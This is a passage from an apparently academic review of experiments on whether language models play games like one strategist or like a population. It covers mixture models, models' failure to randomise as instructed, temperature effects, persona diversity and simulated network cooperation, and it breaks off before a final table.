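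Even if a forgetful player were perfectly rational, its choice frequencies therefore wouldn't show whether it was one player or several. A researcher who observed an exit rate of 1/3 couldn't tell whether it came from one planner who had committed himself at the bar or from a team of twins. Equilibrium is also a poor benchmark for such players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that a finite game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

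### Comparing a few types with one rule

A researcher can still test whether describing conversations by a few stable types helps her predict them. Kuhn's theorem implies that some single rule always predicts them as well as the types do, but that rule may need a thousand probabilities and may not predict behavior in a game it wasn't fitted to. A type is useful if it is simple and carries over from one game to another.

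The standard tool is a finite mixture model. It assumes that each conversation belongs to one of a small number of types, without saying which:

P(moves in a conversation) = Σ share(k) × P(those moves | type k)

The sum runs over the types k. The software sets the shares and each type's behaviour to the values that make the observed moves most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a conversation belongs to each type. With only one type, the formula reduces to one pooled rule for all conversations.

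The economists Dal Bó and Fréchette developed a version for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), often called the strategy frequency estimation method. The researcher lists candidate strategies in advance, such as always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. She assumes that each participant uses one of them throughout and follows it at each move with probability β, slipping otherwise. If a participant makes n moves and m of them match strategy k, then

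P(moves | strategy k) = β^m × (1 − β)^(n − m)

The method estimates β and the share of participants who use each strategy.

In one game in the experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. Grim trigger matches all ten moves, always defect matches nine, and tit for tat matches only the first two. With β at 0.95 and equal starting shares, grim trigger has a probability of about 95%, always defect about 5% and tit for tat almost zero. The game in which GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a cooperative opponent would eliminate always defect. Several opponents are necessary because many strategies produce similar moves against any single one.

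Applying the method to a language model means deciding what replaces the participant. If each conversation counts as a participant, it has to contain several games, so experiments that start a new conversation for every game can't supply the data. Because the method assumes that types exist, it would still return shares for those experiments, such as 55% tit for tat and 45% grim trigger, and a good fit is not evidence that the types exist.

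The evidence has to come from games the researcher left out of the fitting. Suppose a model's conversations contained optimists, pessimists, envious players and trustful players in the same shares as the Barcelona experiment, and that players who followed no rule cooperated half the time. Each conversation consists of a stag hunt and a snowdrift game, followed by a prisoner's dilemma.

| Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Share of conversations | Most likely type | Predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
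|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 20% | Trustful | 93% |
| Cooperates | Defects | 23% | Optimist | 7% |
| Defects | Cooperates | 24% | Pessimist | 6% |
| Defects | Defects | 33% | Envious | 5% |

A pooled rule that ignored the earlier games would predict 23% for every conversation. If each method is scored by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the choices that occurred, the pooled rule would score about 0.58 and the types about 0.80. The types' predictions also differ from the choices of a player who repeats its last move. After defecting in the stag hunt and cooperating in the snowdrift game, the repeater would cooperate again, whereas a pessimist would defect.

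This example also shows why a simple correlation between games isn't enough. Among conversations that cooperated in the stag hunt, 47% would cooperate in the snowdrift game, compared with 42% of those that defected. With 100 conversations, a researcher would probably conclude that the two choices were unrelated, even though most of the conversations had a stable type.

Jackson and colleagues ran a similar test on people, using the types that best fitted a person's other games to predict her choice in a new one. To run it on a model, a researcher would estimate the types from one set of conversations. In a second set, she would use the early games to identify each conversation's type and then predict the choices in the later ones. For a fair comparison, the pooled rule should be able to use the payoffs and the last few moves, since a model that copies its recent answers would otherwise look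 like a population of types.

Prompt wording could also create types that have nothing to do with character. The model described earlier cooperated about 88% of the time under 12 wordings and about 18% under eight others. A mixture model fitted to all 20 wordings would produce two types, a cooperative one with a 60% share and a selfish one with 40%. These types would predict later games in the same conversation very well, but they would be only the two groups of wordings. The researcher can avoid this by comparing only conversations that had the same prompt, or by varying the wording between games within a conversation.

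If the types still predict better after these precautions, the early moves in a conversation contain a compact, transferable summary of how it will continue, which a firm could use to forecast what the model will do next. But a single rule based on the same summary would forecast just as well, so the result would support using types to describe the model without showing that the model contains them.

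## Whether language models can randomise on purpose

Choice frequencies can't separate the readings, but the one-player reading can include the testable claim that the player selects a distribution and then carries it out. Researchers have tested this with games in which a predictable player loses, and with a simpler task in which they give the model the probabilities and ask it only to follow them.

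Foster did both with six models, three open (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

### A game with a known mix

The game is an asymmetric version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested on people in 2001. Row's prize comes first in each cell. The base prize u was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8.

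| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Row plays Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Row does better when the two match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then earns (2 − p)u on average from Left and (1 + p)u from Right. If one of these is larger, Column should always choose that action, and Row could then take advantage. The two are equal when

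2 − p = 1 + p, so p = 1/2

Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns (1 + (k − 1)q)u from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, and these are equal when

1 + (k − 1)q = 2 − q, so q = 1/k

In equilibrium, Row therefore plays Top half the time however large the prize for it, while Column plays Left 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 of the time as k rises. Raising Row's prize changes only Column's behaviour, because each player's mix has to keep the other indifferent and so depends on the other's prizes. A model playing Row that simply goes for its own large prize will choose Top more often as k rises.

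Foster's prompt described a one-time decision against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings, without mentioning equilibrium or randomising. Its 12 variants combined three pairs of letters as action labels, both ways of assigning each pair to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions. For each variant and set of prizes, he collected 40 replies from each open model and 10 from each commercial one, each in a new conversation.

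### One action after the right calculation

When the models reasoned before answering as Row, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8, where the equilibrium share is 50%. At k = 4, five of them chose Top more than 97% of the time, and Gemini chose it 64% of the time.

At k = 2 the two actions are worth the same, and the models chose by list order. As Row, every model chose the first-listed action in at least 96% of replies. Pooled across both orders, the share of Top was about 50% for all six models, as it was for Gemma 4 in the earlier example, but only because Foster listed each action first equally often.

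As Column at k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Left 14.7% of the time and Haiku 16.7%, fairly close to the equilibrium share of 12.5%. This is weak evidence of mixing, because both rates were nearly the same at k = 4, where the equilibrium share is 25%. Foster also read randomly sampled replies from these conditions, including 20 of Haiku's as Column, ten for each action. All 20 tried to work out an equilibrium mix, though a few got it wrong or left it incomplete. Ten then chose Right, mainly because its equilibrium probability was larger, and the other ten chose Left because it gave the players more in total. None of the 20 tried to randomise, so Haiku's rate came from replies that settled on different actions for different reasons.

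In the sampled replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 also computed the mix correctly and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

In a single game, that isn't necessarily a mistake, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. But a player can earn less if the opponent predicts the choice. Suppose k is 8, u is $100 and Row always plays Top. A Column player who knows this plays Right and earns $200 instead of the equilibrium $150, while Row earns $100 instead of $187.50.

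Foster estimated this loss by using half of the replies to each prompt to find an opponent's best action, then scoring that action against the other half. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. Each reply came from a separate conversation without access to the others, so no single reply was predictable from its own record. But on the one-player reading, the player is the whole configuration, and an opponent who has played it before can predict its choices quite well.

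Gemini's play is also hard to attribute to one consistent strategist. In most of its sampled replies as Row, Gemini judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and so chose Right. Gemini never chose Left as Column at k = 4 or k = 8, so a Row player who expected to meet Gemini should have played Bottom.

### Following stated probabilities

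A model that plays the game badly may have chosen the wrong distribution or failed to carry out the right one. Foster's second task tests only whether the model can carry out a distribution it is given. With no opponent or prize, the prompt asks the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1/100 to 99/100, and the other letter the rest of the time.

With reasoning, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time the two probabilities differed. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Following the instructions would have produced about 166 and 666 such replies. Qwen3.8 came closer to the stated probabilities when it answered without reasoning, with an average gap of 9.1 percentage points instead of 18.4.

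Earlier experiments had found similar failures. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to flip a coin. Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, and gave a few tails only at 1.5. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The model chose Rock 75% of the time under one prompt, 90% when they added an instruction to choose randomly, and 87% when they also stated that randomising was the optimal strategy.

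Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to output "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, 100 times at each value of p. The share of ones was close to zero below p = 0.5 and close to one above it. This pattern overrode the models' other biases. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" when asked for an even split, but never chose "sun" once its requested share fell to 49%.

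Yang and Zhang saw the same gap between calculation and choice in a practical problem. A short stretch of genetic code matches two genes equally well, and a laboratory has already traced 1,000 stretches to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. To keep the totals accurate, the model should assign the new stretch to A with probability 40%. All five models they tested calculated this probability, but almost all their answers were then B.

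*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, answered A in all 200 calls. Asked in a single call to describe the same distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The paper measures error as the share of probability that would have to move to turn the observed distribution into the requested one. Averaged over five such tasks, the error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 when it made one choice per call, even with step-by-step instructions for drawing at random. Those instructions start from a random number, but when GPT-4o was asked for a number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

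The average error was about 0.2 for each of three base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for versions of them trained to follow instructions. So the further training behind commercial assistants makes the problem worse, although the base models also had trouble with distributions over five options.

### With earlier choices in view

In a fresh conversation, a model has no record of its earlier choices, so it can't correct for having chosen A too often. Foster therefore ran sequences of ten decisions in which the prompt listed the model's earlier choices. With this list, five of the six models chose A between 49% and 55% of the time when the target was an even split. But these five switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent draws would switch about half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which independent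 draws would produce in about 12.

When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled a quota. Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. The commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the more likely letter. Yang and Zhang found similar quotas when they asked for ten answers in one reply. When the target was 15%, most models' replies clustered around one "1" in ten answers.

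An opponent can exploit a player who alternates, even if the player's overall frequencies match the equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models played 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies under a prompt that stated the 50–50 equilibrium. When the three larger models answered without reasoning, their frequencies were almost exactly right because they alternated. In some games at temperature zero, one player won every round while both players' frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly. In 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed, with neutral labels and no hint, none of the four models came close to the equilibrium.

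These sequences also change what anyone who treats the model as one player has to claim about several games in one conversation. In Foster's history experiment, the models behaved more like players who keep a running tally than players who randomise afresh, at least when the prompt gave the probabilities.

Vidler and Walsh found that two copies of GPT-4o-mini kept tying, and suggested that the model was avoiding losses. In one match of 1,000 rounds, the copies tied 80% of the time, and the moves were 87% Rock, 12% Paper and 1% Scissors. But two players who each chose independently at those rates would tie 0.87² + 0.12² + 0.01² of the time, or 77%, so a shared bias towards Rock is enough to explain most of the ties.

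### A random number on request

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the stated-probability task, the models used it in nearly every decision and usually applied the correct rule, choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

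The models could also use the tool in the game, but the prompt did not give them target probabilities. The next table shows Row's choices at k = 8. The last two columns give the opponent's estimated gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

| Model | Row decisions in which it drew a number | Top, no tool | Top, tool offered | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool offered |
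|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Luna | 80.3% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92.3% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 54.9% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Haiku came closest to doing both steps. It drew a number almost every time, and its choices were close to equilibrium in both roles. Nemotron drew nearly as often but used the wrong probabilities, and as Column it still chose Left in about 31% of decisions at k = 8. Gemma 4 mostly did not use the tool. It drew a number in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the actions are tied, but in only 7% at the higher values of k, where it already favoured one action.

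The tool's description may itself have prompted some models to randomise. Foster acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of the number.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had earlier tested whether models decide to randomise without requiring them to generate the randomness themselves. In the game, each of two players has seven horses of different speeds and races a different one each round. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each round, the software suggested a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. With seven horses left, a model that ignores the suggestion will still match it one time in seven, so matching it much more often than that indicates a decision to randomise.

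Yang tested five models. The weaker ones kept to their own fixed strategies under every prompt. The stronger ones followed the random suggestions much more when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, though this could be simple obedience. They stopped following the suggestions against weak opponents and exploited those opponents' habits instead, which is sensible because the best reply to a predictable player is usually one particular action rather than a random choice.

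### What a higher temperature does

If a model's choices are too predictable, raising the temperature might seem an easy repair. For two options whose token scores differ by g, the softmax formula gives

odds of the higher-scoring option = exp(g / T)

As T rises, the odds approach 1 to 1, so the probability of each choice moves towards a half, whatever the game's payoffs. This brings Row closer to equilibrium only because Row's equilibrium is a half. For Column at k = 8, the equilibrium odds against Left are 7 to 1. If the model favours Left, no temperature can bring Left's share below a half. If it favours Right strongly enough, some temperature will give exactly 7 to 1, but the researcher has to know the equilibrium to find that temperature, and the temperature needed will generally differ at k = 4.

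Foster varied the temperature for the open models when they answered immediately. The table shows the lowest and highest temperatures he kept.

| Model | Temperature | Average share of a prompt's less common action | Top as Row at k = 8 (equilibrium 50%) | Left as Column at k = 8 (equilibrium 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3% | 76.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4% | 65.1% | 54.2% |
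| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 97.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9% | 96.5% | 31.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1 | 36.1% | 55.4% | 53.7% |

The answers to each prompt became more varied, but Column stayed far from equilibrium, and Gemma 4 moved further away. A researcher who looked only at Row might conclude that sampling at a higher temperature makes models more strategic.

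In practice, temperature can also be raised only so far. Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95% of replies were valid, which excluded 2 for Gemma 4 because 13% of its replies in the game were unusable. For some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the gap between GPT-4o's two highest token scores was 14 or more. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, which would give odds of about 1,100 to 1.

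### How people mix

People don't play the equilibrium of Foster's game either. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of the people in Row's position chose Top when the prize was large, almost the same share as the models. The models' tendency to favour their own prize is therefore not evidence that they play less capably than people.

In repeated laboratory games, choice frequencies pooled across people are often closer to equilibrium than those of individual players, which is consistent with Nash's mass-action account. Tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who face such choices often and for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium mix than laboratory players do.

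In the models at k = 2, pooling across prompts hid the same kind of departure that pooling across people had hidden. But the human average describes a group that an opponent might meet, whereas the models' average describes the researcher's balanced set of prompts, and an opponent would meet only the prompt in use.

People and models differ more clearly when the probabilities are known. People tend to match them, so if one option is right 70% of the time, many choose it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. Gemma 4 chose the likelier option in all 23,040 of its immediate answers with unequal probabilities. Always choosing the likelier option is better for predicting an outcome, but it's wrong when the task is to choose with those probabilities, so the models may be treating an instruction to randomise as a question with a best answer.

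People also use outside help to randomise. In one experiment that Foster cites, 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip decide between two lotteries. Yang describes a person who kept losing the horse-race game with clever plans, then got balanced results by using prime numbers to choose horses. It would be inconsistent to credit this person with a mixed strategy but deny Haiku one because its random number came from a tool.

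### A distribution without a decision

Defenders of the one-player reading can reply that a configuration's output is a distribution whether or not the model can randomise on purpose. A model that can't follow an instruction to cooperate 60% of the time may still cooperate in 60% of fresh conversations.

The reply is correct, and it limits what the randomisation studies can show. Jang and colleagues write that for an instruction-tuned model the draw from the assumed distribution "does not exist". Repeated calls are still draws, but from a different distribution, often one with nearly all its probability on a single answer. A partner can use that distribution to predict the model's choice.

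But accepting this reply means giving up the one-player reading's explanation of intermediate rates. If models rarely carry out a mix even when the prompt states it, a 60% cooperation rate is unlikely to come from a decision to cooperate 60% of the time. More likely, the reasoning reached different conclusions in different conversations, as in Haiku's Column replies, or two answer tokens had similar scores. The rate could also come from pooling results across prompts that each push the model firmly towards one choice.

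These sources of variation behave differently from a strategy when the options are reordered or relabelled. A player who chose a 60% rate for a reason should keep it when the options swap places, whereas a rate that comes from two nearly tied tokens can change a lot with a new label. For instance, when Qwen3.8 answered immediately in Foster's game, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labelled J than when it was labelled F.

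The failures also came mostly from games and tasks where the model had to produce a particular mix of choices. Cooperating doesn't require that skill. A model that always cooperated for a stated reason would fail every test in this literature but still be a dependable partner.

A researcher could check cooperation more directly by offering Foster's tool in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and recording whether the model draws a random number. If the model cooperated in 60% of conversations but almost never drew a number, she would have good reason to doubt that it had chosen to cooperate at that rate.

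## Whether samples differ from one another as people do

The members of a population must differ from one another, even if none of them can randomise. If a hundred people each decide on two occasions whether to cooperate, one person's two choices will usually be more alike than the choices of two different people. For the population reading to hold, simulated characters should also differ from one another more than each one varies between occasions, and they should differ in the ways that people do.

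If people differ in how likely they are to cooperate, two choices by the same person will agree more often than choices by two different people. Suppose 60 of 100 people always cooperate and 40 always defect. One person's two choices agree every time, while two strangers' choices agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If all 100 instead cooperate at random with probability 0.6, both figures are 52%. The expected cooperation rate is 60% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

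Fresh conversations with the same prompt are independent draws, so they start out like the second group. Differences between conversations can come only from their later content or from different starting prompts.

### Variety from sampling alone

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, tried to create different participants by varying temperature. Using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model long since superseded, they repeated a psychology experiment in which people read short stories about two characters of the same gender and said which one a pronoun such as "she" referred to. Each simulated participant was one long conversation with its own temperature between 0.2 and 1, and all its earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

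In the first experiment, the variance of the responses was 0.055 for people and 0.024 for the simulated participants. When the prompt gave the simulated participants different names, titles and countries, the variance was even lower, at 0.017. Both shortfalls were statistically significant.

The variance of 0.024 may not reflect any real differences between participants. The figures seem to describe participants' average answers, since single answers that split 60–40 would have a variance of 0.24. Each participant judged 12 ambiguous stories. If every participant had answered at random with the same 60–40 odds, their averages would have had a variance of 0.24 / 12 = 0.02, nearly as large as 0.024.

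In one later experiment, the temperature-based participants varied slightly more than people (0.043 against 0.034), but the difference wasn't significant. In another, they varied much less (0.008 against 0.020) because the model almost always chose the same interpretation.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to measure differences between individuals separately from each individual's inconsistency. They started from an experiment in which people chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with a word, and later chose again. For each word, they compared the distance between one person's two colours with the average distance between different people's colours. The colours chosen by the same person were closer together than those chosen by different people.

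Murthy and colleagues put the same question to ten open models for 199 words, with 150 simulated subjects and two answers per word. To create variety, they raised the temperature as high as 2 or gave each subject a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and job. As controls, they put unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question. They scored each group with

score = average of |own distance − average distance between subjects| / √2

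People scored 15.82, and no model reached human-like diversity. No model did so in a second task either, where subjects judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

Random variation also raises the score, which is a weakness. Suppose every subject answers red half the time and blue half the time, and the distance between red and blue is 100. Half the subjects give the same colour twice, so the distance between their own two answers is 0, and for the other half it is 100. The average distance between subjects is about 50, so each subject's own distance differs from it by 50, and the score is about 35 even though the subjects are identical.

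This makes the models' failure more convincing, since noisy models had an unfair advantage and still fell short. But it makes comparisons between models harder to interpret, because a higher score might only reflect noisier answers.

### Variety from personas

Personas give each simulated participant lasting traits, so they are a better source of stable differences than temperature. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) based personas on 7,530 respondents to a large American election survey in 2016 or 2020, using details such as age, race, income, party and ideology. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how warmly each persona felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 100.

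The average ratings were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, but the answers varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups. Compressed variance of this kind can badly mislead someone planning a survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to have a 99% chance of detecting that the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party had grown since 2012. The required number is approximately

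n = 18.4 × (standard deviation / change)²

In the human data the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4, so a survey would need about 300 people. In the simulated data the change was 12.5 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, which suggested that 33 would be enough.

The simulated respondents also differed too little within each party and too much between the parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans showed a similar exaggeration. When the researchers used personal characteristics to predict the ratings, 48% of the estimated effects differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

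These results come from an outdated model, whose answers to the same prompt changed between April and July 2023. But the same problems appear in newer work.

#### Sixteen personas in a repeated game

Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The study has a single author and covers essentially one model, GPT-4.1, though he registered his main predictions before collecting the data. He wrote 16 one-sentence personas, one for each combination of two age bands and three contrasts: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. Each persona played six games in each of four conditions, which combined two wordings with a 10% or 90% chance that the game would continue after each round. The analysis used only first-round moves.

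The estimate of how much variation lay between personas depends on how far one trusts six games per persona. If both players under a persona cooperated in all six, the persona might always cooperate, or it might cooperate 90% of the time and have done so in every game by chance. A Bayesian analysis represents this uncertainty with a prior, which here works like adding a few imaginary games to the record.

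In each game, neither, one or both players cooperate. One of Nakajima's priors adds half an imaginary game to each of these three outcomes, which lowers the estimated cooperation rate for this persona from 100% to 90%. Another adds a whole game to each, which lowers the estimate to 83% and allows more variation within the persona.

Across the four conditions, the share of variance that lay between personas was 63% to 71% under the half-game prior, 47% to 53% under the whole-game prior, and 85% to 96% when the records were taken at face value. The personas clearly behaved differently, but the data are not enough to tell whether most of the variation lay between them.

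The spread between personas wasn't compressed either. The standard deviation was between 0.42 and 0.48, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 in human experiments with somewhat different rules. But much of this spread was built into the prompts, which gave half the personas at least two of the three traits that lean towards cooperation. Those eight personas cooperated 62% to 87% of the time, depending on the condition, while the other eight cooperated 8% to 18% of the time.

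The average also looked human. Three of the four conditions, at 43%, 43% and 51%, fell within the range of 36% to 63% that Nakajima had set in advance, and the fourth, at 35%, missed it by about one percentage point. A human-like average is only weak evidence that the personas respond to the game as people would.

The chance of another round matters because it determines whether cooperation can pay. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ be the chance of continuing. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperating throughout earns 3 / (1 − δ) on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

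3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ ≥ 1/2

A strategic player has reason to treat a 90% chance of continuing very differently from a 10% chance. When Nakajima raised the chance from 10% to 90%, the personas' average cooperation rose by 8 percentage points under each wording. The 95% intervals ran from about −17 to +33 and from −18 to +33, so the true effect could be large, zero or negative.

His range for the averages couldn't have revealed the problem. It allowed a cooperation rate anywhere from 36% to 63% in both conditions, so the change between them could be anything from −27 to +27 points. One persona appeared to respond strongly, cooperating 33% of the time at the low chance and 75% at the high one. But Nakajima found this response by searching many candidates without correcting for the search, and he now treats it only as something to replicate.

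GPT-4.1 without a persona showed far less variety. Under one wording it cooperated in none of 40 first-round choices. When Nakajima closely paraphrased the sentence about the chance of another round and moved it elsewhere in the prompt, the model cooperated in 37 of 40. A researcher who treated these draws as an implicit population would have counted 40 defectors under the first prompt and three under the second.

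The same change of wording raised the persona group's average by only 7 to 8 points. Personas may therefore make behaviour less dependent on wording, but they may also work partly by disrupting the prompt. Nakajima found that in one version of the game, adding any of the personas reversed the model's choice. He didn't test a meaningless sentence of the same length, so he can't tell whether the persona's traits or just the extra text caused the reversal. In a less formal test, a Gemini model didn't show the same pattern of variation.

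#### Persona collapse

Sixteen short personas are a small population, and *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger one of 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and nationality to hobbies and physical appearance. Eight models took on each persona to answer a 44-item personality questionnaire, judge 131 moral scenarios and write self-introductions. The paper uses "persona collapse" for cases where a model is given many different personas and the differences between them disappear from its behaviour.

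They compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured coverage, the share of people with at least one simulated persona nearby. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. They also estimated how many independent dimensions the answers varied along, which was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, a role-play model, reached 22.3, but its coverage was 0.06 because its answers varied widely in ways that people's do not.

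When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage rose only slightly and stayed far below that of people. In 17 of the 131 moral scenarios, one small model gave the same answer for every persona.

Each persona wrote three self-introductions, so variation within personas can be compared directly with variation between them. For features of the writing, the intraclass correlation (the share of variance that lay between personas) ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 across the eight models. In seven of them, differences among a persona's own three texts accounted for more than half the variation. These figures describe writing style and don't show how much personas would differ in a prisoner's dilemma.

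On personality traits, the models had the opposite problem. Most followed their instructions closely, so a persona described as highly extraverted gave highly extraverted answers. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between personas high and low in a trait, using the standard deviation within each group as the unit. The models that followed the personas best had gaps of more than 6 standard deviations, and one had a gap of 13.7. Xiao and colleagues put typical differences between groups of people at about 0.1 to 0.5.

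That comparison exaggerates the problem. The human figures are differences between groups such as men and women, whereas the personas differ in the trait that the questionnaire measures. People sorted by extraversion would also show a large gap. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third and bottom third differ by about 4 standard deviations of the scores within each third. The gaps of 4.1 and 4.2 in two of the models may therefore be fairly ordinary, but gaps of 8 to 14 are too large.

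So the same model may produce personas that are caricatures when their descriptions clearly imply an answer to a question, and nearly identical when they don't. The samples can be treated as a population only if a high share of the variance is between personas, but a high share is not evidence that the personas differ as people do.

### Groups that cooperate like people

When many simulated players interact, a group can match human behaviour over time even if its members don't. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each player made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2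 and 16. In control versions, the experimenters reshuffled the neighbours every round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models on the lattice and kept Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. They queried the model separately for each move, describing what the player's neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

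The researchers then calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The table gives the average of these shares and their standard deviation, which measures how much players differed.

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
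| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Varied network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the lattice, the simulated players varied hardly more than identical players would. For instance, if every player cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.064 in their cooperation rates.

On the varied network with fixed neighbours, the model's spread nearly matched people's. When the experimenters reshuffled the neighbours, the model's spread fell on both networks, while people's rose. The simulated players therefore probably differed mainly because of their positions in the network, whereas people seem to have differed wherever they were placed. One would expect this of the simulated players if every node runs the same configuration and the prompt contains no lasting description of the player.

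Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also measured how far players' cooperation shares would have to shift, on average, for one group's distribution to match another's. On the varied network with fixed neighbours, the distance between Llama 4 and people was 0.091. Identical players who cooperated at random at the human average rate were closer to people, at 0.074. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's players don't vary as people do. But the model's average cooperation was also 0.091 below the human average, which could account for the whole distance. The model's failure to reproduce human variety is much clearer on the lattice.

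The simulated players also responded to their neighbours differently from people. In the human experiment, a player's likelihood of cooperating rose roughly linearly with the number of neighbours they had seen cooperate. The simulated players' response was often steeper, and on the fixed lattice, those who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated.

Random temperatures and three simple personas, such as a student, changed the results very little. Replacing 20% of the players with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to people's, especially on the reshuffled lattice. This supports the idea that the group lacked variety, because random players cooperate half the time and most of the others cooperate much less often. But the researchers added this variety themselves, and the players' responses to neighbours still didn't match people's.

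### Choosing differently from one another

Some situations reward people for differing, such as choosing a less crowded road. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) based a test on this. They asked 301 people and 16 models that are no longer current to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. One group could give any valid answer, another earned a reward for matching an unknown partner, and a third earned one for giving a different answer from their partner. Each model answered every question 50 times in fresh conversations.

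The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same:

agreement rate = Σ p(r)²

where p(r) is the probability of answer r. The table gives the average over 12 topics.

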